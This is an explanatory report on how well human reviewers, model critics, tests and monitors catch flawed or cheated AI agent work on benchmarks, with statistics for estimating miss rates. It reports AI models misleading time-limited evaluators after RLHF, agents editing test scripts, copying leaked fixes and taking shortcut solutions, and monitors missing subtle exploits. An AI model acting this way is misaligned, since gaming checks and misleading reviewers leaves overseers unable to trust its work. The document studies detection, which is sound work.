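Software engineers were studying review speed long before models wrote much code. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from a method in which developers review their own work. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) reports that reviewers in that study who read fewer than 200 lines an hour found 56% to 66% of the defects, while those who read more than 800 found only 29% to 33%. At those speeds, a 600-line program would take more than three hours or less than 45 minutes to review.

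Kemerer and Paulk controlled for several other factors, but they did not assign the reading speeds. People who read slowly may also be more careful in other ways.

An experiment that did assign time pressure found a much smaller effect. In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 students look for defects in the requirements for a cash machine and an online shop while also writing test cases. In the hurried condition, students earned fewer points for every extra minute they used. Students found an average of 4.32 defects in hurried reviews and 4.77 in unhurried ones. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a moderate loss under time pressure to a slight gain.

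Students found 5.9 defects per hour in the hurried condition and 4.3 in the other, which implies sessions of roughly 45 and 65 minutes. The hurried students used about a third less time and found perhaps a tenth fewer defects. This is weak evidence about slow re-audits, where the time per item can rise from a few minutes to two hours.

Across both conditions, students who spent longer found more defects (a correlation of 0.43), but here they chose how long to spend. Experience may also have mattered. Students who had never worked in the software industry found 5.1 defects unhurried and 4.1 hurried, while students with industry experience found no fewer when hurried. That pattern could easily be chance (p = 0.08), but it would make sense if knowledge partly made up for lack of time.

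### More hours or more people

A re-audit with a fixed budget can give one reviewer more time or use more reviewers. Mäntylä and Itkonen compared these options by seeding a text editor with defects and having students test it. In one year, each student tested it for exactly two hours. The next year's students could take as long as they liked and spent 9.9 hours on average. Five of the time-limited testers, working separately for a total of 10 hours, found 71% more defects than one tester without a time limit.

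The comparison is not randomised, since the groups came from different years and only one worked in a supervised classroom. Older inspection data that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite are also less favourable to extra people. One reader found 18% of the defects in four hours, while two readers with two hours each found 16%. With six hours in total, one reader found 21% and three readers found 22.5%. None of those readers was under time pressure, because the researchers counted what each had found by a certain hour.

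Extra reviewers also tend to miss the same things, which limits how much they help. In another experiment that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, a single tester found 56.5% of the defects on average and a pair found 73.0%. If the two testers' misses had been independent, a pair would have found about 81%.

### Three minutes, ten minutes and a trained model

How much time a reviewer needs also depends on who or what produced the work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people with a time limit could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to approve of.

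Their 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a story, along with its argument for that answer. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is far more than most people can read in three minutes. Another 10 evaluators, all students with Python experience, had 10 minutes to check a program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

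| Task | What the training rewarded | Time limit | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted approval of answers to these questions | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

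These miss rates rose by 18 to 24 points while the models' actual accuracy barely changed. The evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

Evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests for each program. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. After training, they could pass all three to five, although some did worse on the benchmark's own tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests.

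Wen and colleagues kept the time limit fixed, so they did not measure the effect of another ten minutes. The official answers to the story questions came from three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that careful reading can answer them. But those people did not see a model's arguments for the wrong answer.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the training half of the study in a follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training was given stories cut so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from them. When they restored the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they re-ran. Wen and colleagues replied that limited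 information was part of the design.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the original evaluators did approve that many wrong answers. The models were small and are now long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest, but a time limit that is long enough for checking one model's output can still be too short for another's.

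### What a critic adds to a human reviewer

Even a 50-minute review can miss bugs. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out problems in code. To test it, contractors put subtle bugs into model-written programs, and other contractors tried to find them. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run code and look things up. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer of the bugs than the models did.

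McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and the next is that they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. They also believe that some people could have outperformed the models of the time. Those models are now outdated, and current ones would presumably find more.

The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

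The 24% and 6% figures don't establish a fourfold improvement because they have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If those were a quarter of all the answers, the contractors with critiques confirmed problems in 6% of the total, the same share that the second contractors found without help. The result still shows that a critic can direct people to errors that an earlier rater missed.

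A more direct comparison comes from contractors who reviewed code containing known bugs with and without the critic. Those with the critic wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews. They also reported more nonexistent bugs, though fewer than the critic alone did. Assisted reviews can therefore find more errors but also overcount them.

### Comparing every file with every other

Careful experts can miss a flaw because they never compare the two relevant files. The creators of ScienceAgentBench and nine subject experts reviewed its 102 tasks in several rounds. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, later gave models each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and asked them to look for contradictions. The models found 12 defects that the reviews had missed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them.

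Some of these errors are very simple. One instruction specifies a file of heart recordings to analyse, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another requires a list of drugs written as SMILES strings (a text code for molecules), but the grading script checks for the drug's ordinary name.

Tu and colleagues attribute such errors to creators being so close to their own solutions that unstated choices seem obvious. If that is right, a fresh reader who checks the files against each other may help more than extra hours from someone who knows the answer. The repair of SWE-bench Pro fits this explanation, since a second engineer had to write a solution without having seen the original.

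The model audit was quick and inexpensive. Auditing 50 tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench, with five models cost less than $15. But the five models together missed four of the 24 issues that experts had corrected there.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether access to agents' work helps. When they added the agent's program and its grading log, one model's score on the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects rose from 10 to 11, a difference too small to establish much. Results on BIXBench were mixed. But access to the transcript is essential for detecting copied fixes.

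### Reading a test and running it

Rajan has the clearest evidence that execution matters, from an attempt to repair hackable tasks. A model wrote new tests meant to block known exploits, so each test had to pass on the gold patch and fail on the exploit. A model judge read each test and decided whether it met this condition, and Rajan then ran the tests to check.

The judge decided 92 times that a test would block the exploit, and running the code could settle 61 of these verdicts. Of those 61, the judge was right in 31 and wrong in 30. In 14 of the wrong cases the test rejected the gold patch, and in the other 16 the test accepted both the gold patch and the exploit.

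These errors matter even more for whole tasks, because a task is fixed only if the repair blocks every exploit. In the run with the fairest comparison, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were fixed, but execution confirmed only one.

Running each new test on the gold patch first is an easy way to remove tests that reject correct work. This check would have stopped 65 of the 105 tests for which it gave a clear result. But even in runs that included it, 16 of the judge's 42 decidable verdicts were wrong, because the remaining tests could still miss the exploit.

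The experiment covers only a few tasks, one family of models and a judge that could not run anything. A good human reader might have done better. Still, the experiment compares reading and running on the same tests, which most of the re-audits cannot do.

Execution can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Rajan's script at first applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. The published figures come from a corrected version that stops with an error if a patch does not apply in full. Reviewers also have to choose inputs that expose bugs. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run every program, but their few simple tests often missed the bug.

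### Flaws that only capable agents reach

Strong models' failures helped OpenAI's engineers, and 39 of the tasks flagged in the repair of SWE-bench Pro were found only through failed runs. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that some flaws are hard to find until agents become this capable. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks each require an agent to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data.

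Once the best agents were scoring near the maximum, Nadgir and colleagues had models search the transcripts for suspicious passes and failures, then inspected the flagged tasks and every failure by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answers in the key. Another 20 tasks allowed a shortcut, such as reading the result from a saved file instead of running the analysis.

A weaker agent might be unable to install the software. It would then fail sound and flawed tasks alike, so its failures would provide little information about the tasks. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are impossible. If an agent solves 51% of the sound ones, about a third of its failures are on impossible tasks, compared with 83% if it solves 95%.

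On the corrected benchmark, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 51% of the tasks with one set of supporting software and 95% with another. The agent's ability to expose flaws therefore depends on its supporting software as well as the model.

The argument is convincing, but Nadgir and colleagues don't compare strong and weak agents' transcripts under the same review. Someone could also have found many of the shortcuts by searching the files for the answers. In a companion set of tasks from other fields, the team had already checked three agents' transcripts and corrected the tasks. After reviewing transcripts from 12 more agents, they removed five of the remaining 24 tasks and regraded another. Some of the new agents used older models than the first three did, so the number and variety of runs may matter as much as the agents' strength.

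For exploits, the evidence is better, because Rajan's comparison of an older and a newer attacker changed only the model.

### Which ingredients have controlled evidence

The evidence is strongest for execution, at least for questions that running code can answer, such as whether a test rejects an exploit. Running code can't settle whether a task requires a certain behaviour, which is why two audits of DeepSWE could run similar comparisons and reach such different error rates. Model critics also have reasonably direct support from McAleese and colleagues' comparison of assisted and unassisted reviewers, though the extra false alarms count against them.

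The evidence that more time helps is weak. A controlled experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues tested only a modest difference in time, and its result was inconclusive. The large differences in the inspection research come from people who chose their own reading speed. More time probably helps when a reviewer would otherwise have to skip most of the material, as when they have three minutes to review a long story. The evidence that several reviewers do better than one also comes from uncontrolled comparisons.

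The effect of expertise is even harder to isolate, because the experts in these audits nearly always had more time and better sources as well. An experiment could test it by randomly giving engineers and less experienced programmers either ten minutes or two hours to review tasks with known flaws, and letting only half of each group run code.

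## What the audits imply about the miss rate of routine grading

Most of the audits measured the share of accepted work that is bad. The miss rate is the share of bad work that gets accepted, and estimating it also requires information about the work the grader rejected, the items nobody re-checked and the auditors' own mistakes.

### From the false-pass share to the miss rate

Let *A* mean that the routine grader accepts a piece of work, and *B* that the work is bad. The false-pass share is then P(*B* | *A*) and the miss rate is P(*A* | *B*). Bayes' rule connects them:

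P(*A* | *B*) = P(*B* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*B* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*B* | not *A*) P(not *A*)].

An audit of passes gives P(*B* | *A*), the share of accepted work that was bad, and the published score gives P(*A*), the share of all work that was accepted. Calculating the miss rate also requires P(*B* | not *A*), the share of rejected work that really was bad, which neither source provides.

An audit of passing runs can measure the share of passes that are false, but the miss rate also depends on how many of the failed runs were bad. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,000 runs, 805 passed, and their audit refuted 61 of those, or 7.6%. If all 195 failed runs were bad, the tests accepted 61 of 256 bad runs, a miss rate of 24%. But OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks in this benchmark, most of which have tests that reject correct work. If the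 model had solved all 82 correctly both times and the tests had rejected the work, 164 of the failed runs would be good, and the tests would have accepted 61 of 92 bad runs, a miss rate of 66%.

If its verdicts are right, an audit of passes gives a minimum miss rate, calculated by assuming that every failure is bad. Finding a maximum also requires reviewing a random sample of the failures.

The same calculation changes the comparison with SWE-bench Pro, where 751 of 1,462 runs passed and the audit refuted 219 of those passes. The false-pass share there is 29.2%, nearly four times as high. But the floor for the miss rate is 219 out of 930 (the 711 failing runs plus the 219 refuted passes), which is also 24%. So the tests in SWE-bench Pro may be no more lenient. The model did more bad work on the harder benchmark, so accepting the same fraction of it produces more false passes. *A tutorial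 in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives a formula for the same effect in medical testing, where the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is, even when the test stays the same.

### Auditing only what looks suspicious

As with ImageNet's labels, an audit that reviews only flagged items gives a floor for the error rate. Two-phase sampling fixes this. Reviewers check the flagged items and also a random sample of the rest. In an invented example, a monitor flags 100 of 1,100 passing runs:

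| | Runs | Reviewed | Found bad | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,100 | 200 | 65 | 110 |

The flagged runs alone give a minimum of 60 in 1,100, or 5.5%. Each unflagged run in the sample represents ten such runs, so the five bad ones represent about 50, which raises the estimate to 10%.

Based on the random sample, the monitor caught 60 of an estimated 110 bad runs (55%). Using the sample count without scaling it up would give 60 of 65, overstating the catch rate as 92%.

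Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but only a tenth of those with a normal scan do. The scan appears to detect 91% of cancers, but the corrected figure is 57%.

The correction is unreliable when the sample contains few bad items. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for five in 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, which puts the total between 7% and 16%. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate with so few missed cases.

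Northcutt and colleagues used a two-phase design on ImageNet, but most agent audits lack a random sample of unflagged items. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and let them edit the test files. People reviewed the runs that model judges or other automated checks had flagged, plus a few others as a spot check. On problems with unambiguous answers, GPT-5 missed none of the confirmed cases of cheating. That is encouraging, but people probably never reviewed any case that every check missed, so such a case wouldn't count against GPT-5.

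### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

Reviewers reject some good work and accept some bad work. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this kind of error, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the authors of a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways in which an item can test positive. For an audit, let *p* be the true share of bad work, *d* the share of bad work that reviewers reject and *f* the share of good work that they reject. The rejection rate they report is then

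*r* = *d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the gold patches, so *f* is 0.32. They rejected slightly over 60% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, so *r* is about 0.60. If they catch every bad patch, *d* is 1, and the share of passing patches that are truly bad is

(0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.28 / 0.68 = 41%.

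METR's adjustment gives the same answer. It divides 0.40 by 0.68, which implies that 59% of the passing patches are good and 41% are bad. The bad share, 1 − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), equals (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), which is the Rogan–Gladen formula with *d* = 1. The adjustment therefore implicitly assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch.

That is probably too generous, since the maintainers couldn't run their projects' automatic checks. If they catch 80% of bad patches, the estimate becomes 0.28/0.48, or 58%, and if they catch 70%, it becomes 74%. Detection can't be below 60% in this calculation, because the maintainers would then have rejected fewer patches than they did, even if every patch were bad.

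These estimates give a miss rate for patches that maintainers should not merge, including those with poor code quality. The models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. Of every 100 attempts, 23 would pass the tests but be unfit to merge if maintainers catch every bad patch, and 33 would if they catch 80%. If the 44 attempts that fail the tests are all bad too, the tests miss 34% of bad patches in the first case and 43% in the second.

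The 41% also has a large sampling error. Assuming perfect detection, Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 14 points on either side. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from having only 47 gold patches, so a future study would gain more from adding gold patches than from adding AI-written ones. The true margin is wider because the formula treats patches as independent, and many of these patches address the same tasks.

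The maintainers may also have accepted gold patches more readily than other good patches if they recognised some as fixes that their projects had merged. If they would reject 40% of good but unfamiliar patches and every bad one, the estimated share of bad patches falls to 0.20/0.60, or 33%. The correction works only if the error rates also apply to the items under audit, and Edwards and colleagues suspect that few researchers use it mainly because they lack suitable error rates.

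Planting known problems is one way to measure detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds exploits into command-line tasks so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. It is meant to measure exploitation without a fallible reviewer, but reviewers could also read the transcripts and compare their verdicts with the program's. They might be worse at catching exploits that nobody planted.

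### When the correction gives an impossible answer

Audits by models have the same problem, and a total can look about right despite large errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes given their product. It estimated their size and tried nearby primes until the product matched, instead of using the number theory the problem was meant to test.

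Specialists labelled 300 solutions and found shortcuts in 35.2%. A panel of models caught only 61% of the specialists' cases. In every 100 solutions, it missed about 14 shortcuts and wrongly flagged about 11 sound solutions. Because these errors nearly cancelled, the panel's overall flag rate of 32.4% was close to the specialists' rate.

Ren and colleagues describe all the rates they report as lower bounds because the panel misses so many cases. That doesn't follow. These figures imply that the panel flags about 17% of sound solutions, so it would overcount whenever the true rate is below roughly 30%. For the model Kimi-K3, they report a rate of 12.3%. The correction then gives

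(0.123 − 0.168) / (0.612 − 0.168) = −10%,

which is impossible. The panel's error rates on the labelled solutions evidently do not apply to Kimi-K3's. This isn't surprising, because Ren and colleagues chose more than a third of the labelled solutions from those that an earlier detector had flagged. That probably gave them more sound solutions that look suspicious than an ordinary sample contains.

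*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to scores from model judges, using a human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's error rates. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected score becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *d* − *f* is then small. It also notes that reusing a judge's error rates for a new model assumes the judge behaves the same way on both models' answers.

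Rare exploits are especially hard to count this way. A monitor like METR's best one catches 87% of reward hacking and falsely flags 5% of honest runs. If it flags 56 of 1,000 runs, the corrected cheating rate is 0.7%. If it flags 45, the corrected rate is −0.6%. A difference of 11 flags could easily arise by chance, so the flags alone aren't enough to tell a little cheating from none.

Auditors can also err mainly in one direction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a model with web search to check whether works cited by other models exist. When the search worked badly, the checker failed to find some real works and counted them as fabricated. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

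### Estimating what two filters both missed

If two filters search the same runs, the overlap in what they find gives some indication of how much both missed. Ecologists use this idea, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

When METR compared its two filters, the high-score filter found three cases of reward hacking and the monitor found four, with two in common and five in total. The high-score filter had caught two of the monitor's four (50%), and the monitor had caught two of the high-score filter's three (67%). If the monitor catches 67% of all cases, its four finds imply a total of six. In general, for two filters that find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases with *m* in common, the estimated total is

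*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

So the filters would have missed one case. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. It multiplies the number of cases found only in the first source by the number found only in the second, then divides by the number found in both. For METR's filters, this gives 1 × 2 / 2 = 1.

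This simple estimate is biased in small samples. Chapman's version reduces the bias:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 4 × 5 / 3 − 1 = 5.7.

Seven finds with two in common are far too few to establish that the filters found nearly everything, although the estimate of about six suggests they did. If only one case had overlapped, the simple estimate would have been 12. Even if there were 20 cases and the filters worked independently, they would share at least two finds about 9% of the time.

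A larger sample would not correct for shared blind spots. Suppose there are 20 bad runs, ten with blatant exploits and ten with subtle ones. Each filter independently catches 80% of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones. On average, each finds eight, with 6.4 in common, and the formula gives 8 × 8 / 6.4 = 10, which includes all the blatant exploits but none of the subtle ones.

METR's filters could easily have this problem, since a crude exploit is likely both to produce an implausible score and to look strange in the transcript. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that when a case in one source of disease records is more likely to appear in the other, the estimated total is too low. It recommends using at least three sources, because you can't tell whether two sources are independent from those two alone. A third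 filter would help METR too, though it wouldn't reveal an exploit that all three miss.

The capture–recapture formula can also overestimate when filters detect different kinds of problem. The last two audits in the repair of SWE-bench Pro flagged 161 and 54 tasks, with 15 in common, which gives an estimate of 580 flawed tasks out of 731. That estimate is unreliable because the formula needs confirmed problems of the same kind, whereas these audits found different kinds of flaw and engineers later rejected many of the flags.

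### When a random sample contains no errors

An audit that finds no errors in a random sample still sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no bad items among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean items, for example, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

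The approximation is too rough for very small samples. If the ten random o3 queries that OpenAI shared with METR were all clean, it would give a limit of 30% instead of the exact 26%.

Of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs, 0.2% passed by gaming the grader. To show that a rate is below that level, someone would have to read about 1,500 random transcripts and find no cases. CAISI therefore suggests using models to search transcripts at scale, but people then have to trust the models' verdicts on the transcripts they do not read.

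The limit also applies only to errors that auditors can recognise. If they notice a fraction *d* of the bad items, the formula becomes 3/(*dn*), so when they notice half, 300 apparently clean items limit the rate to about 2%. If they can't recognise a certain exploit at all, *d* is zero and no number of apparently clean items limits its rate.

The rule of three also works when a grader catches none of the known errors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. Since the gate caught none of these, its detection rate is probably below 3/23, or 13%, and its miss rate at least 87%. However, the rule assumes that the defects are independent, and they may share causes.

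Only the human review could reveal the defects this gate missed. The Rogan–Gladen correction would not help, because a grader that never flags anything has *r*, *d* and *f* all equal to zero, so the formula becomes 0/0.

### Exploits that no test of the code can catch

Tests run only the final code, so no matter how good they are, they miss nearly all cases where an agent copied a correct fix. Their miss rate is about as high for most other exploits in how the agent reached its solution, except those that the grader undoes, such as edits to SWE-bench's test files.

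Better tests catch more wrong code. In the *EvilGenie* experiment, Claude Code passed the visible tests on 70 of the 145 unambiguous problems, but nine of those solutions were wrong or relied on cheating. Gabor and colleagues had held back tests that the agent couldn't see, and these rejected six of the nine. The other three passed every test with shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general.

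Claude Code also failed the visible tests on 75 problems, so there were 84 bad solutions in total. The visible tests alone missed nine of them (11%), and all the tests together missed three (4%). Both rates could be higher, because people did not review every solution that looked legitimate.

In another run, Google's Gemini changed the test script, but its final solution was correct and passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. A simple check for edited files revealed the change, which more tests would not have done.

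Zhang and colleagues describe a gate with a similar limitation. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not respond or violates a fixed check. A model also scores each conversation for quality, but the gate ignores those scores, so a better scoring model would not change which conversations pass. The model reported suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 125.

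### Why miss rates do not carry over

The audits give very different miss rates, depending on the grader, the model and what counts as bad work:

| Grader | Work counted as bad | Model | False-pass share | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest tests, visible and held back | Wrong or cheated solutions | Claude Code | 5% | At least 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified tests | Failed runs and violated requirements | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | At least 24% |
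| SWE-bench Pro tests | Failed runs and violated requirements | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | At least 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified tests | Patches that maintainers should not merge | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | 41% | At least 34% |
| SWE-bench Pro tests | Failed runs and copied fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | At least 81% |
| Ordering agent's gate | Defects found by people | Ordering agent | – | At least 87% |

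The benchmark rows are based on the assumptions that the audits' verdicts are right and that every failed run was bad. The last row is calculated with the rule of three and counts defects rather than whole conversations.

The 81% miss rate is calculated from Jain's audit of Opus 4.8, in which about 55 of every 100 runs passed with copied fixes and 13 failed. The tests therefore accepted 55 of the 68 runs they should have rejected. On the same benchmark, the lower bound on the miss rate for GPT-5.6 Sol's violated requirements is only 24%. After Cursor closed the leaks, the same tests had far fewer copied fixes to miss. A miss rate therefore also depends on which exploits the set-up allows.

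The miss rate depends on the model being graded, even when everything else stays the same. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people under the same time limit approved 41% of one model's wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards. The miss rate can also vary by subject. The panel that Ren and colleagues used caught 76% of the invalid shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

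So there is no good reason to apply one row's miss rate to a new benchmark. Averaging the rows would be worse, because the result would depend mostly on which audits were available.

### Do published audits exaggerate the problem?

A team that re-checks a benchmark and finds nothing wrong has less to publish. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from benchmarks with serious flaws, and some overstate their rates by chance.

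Chance alone can have a large effect on small audits. Suppose many teams each check 50 passing runs, 4% of all passing runs are bad, and a team publishes only if it finds at least four bad ones. About 14% of the teams would publish, and they would report an average rate of 9%, more than twice the true rate.

Chance can't explain the results of the larger audits. If the true rate were 4%, an audit of 751 passing runs would practically never find 219 bad ones. Selection is a bigger concern, because auditors often begin with a benchmark that already looks suspicious, as OpenAI did with the tasks that o3 kept failing. This makes the average published rate a poor estimate for unaudited benchmarks, but it doesn't affect the findings about the audited ones. For example, a test that requires a function name the task never mentions is flawed regardless of why someone checked it.

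Audits that find low rates also get published. Hamin and Edelman reported successful solution contamination in 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs and 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Rajan confirmed 0.9% of DeepSWE's passing patches as wrong, and Luo and colleagues found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro. These results don't show how many audits remain unpublished.

A company may also prefer not to announce serious flaws it finds in its own benchmark or frequent cheating by its own model. Nobody knows whether this outweighs the tendency to publish striking findings.

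A better safeguard is to decide what to audit before looking at the results. Before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical corrections, as well as a title to use for each experiment if it found nothing. Naboulsi then reported that one of the main predictions had failed. Auditors of benchmarks could likewise register the sample and the definition of bad work in advance.

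Public transcripts would also help, because outsiders could check benchmarks that the original evaluators had no reason to re-examine. CAISI notes that SWE-bench's public logs made this possible after someone discovered that agents could read the projects' later history. Others could then review the old submissions and work out how much the leak had affected the leaderboard.
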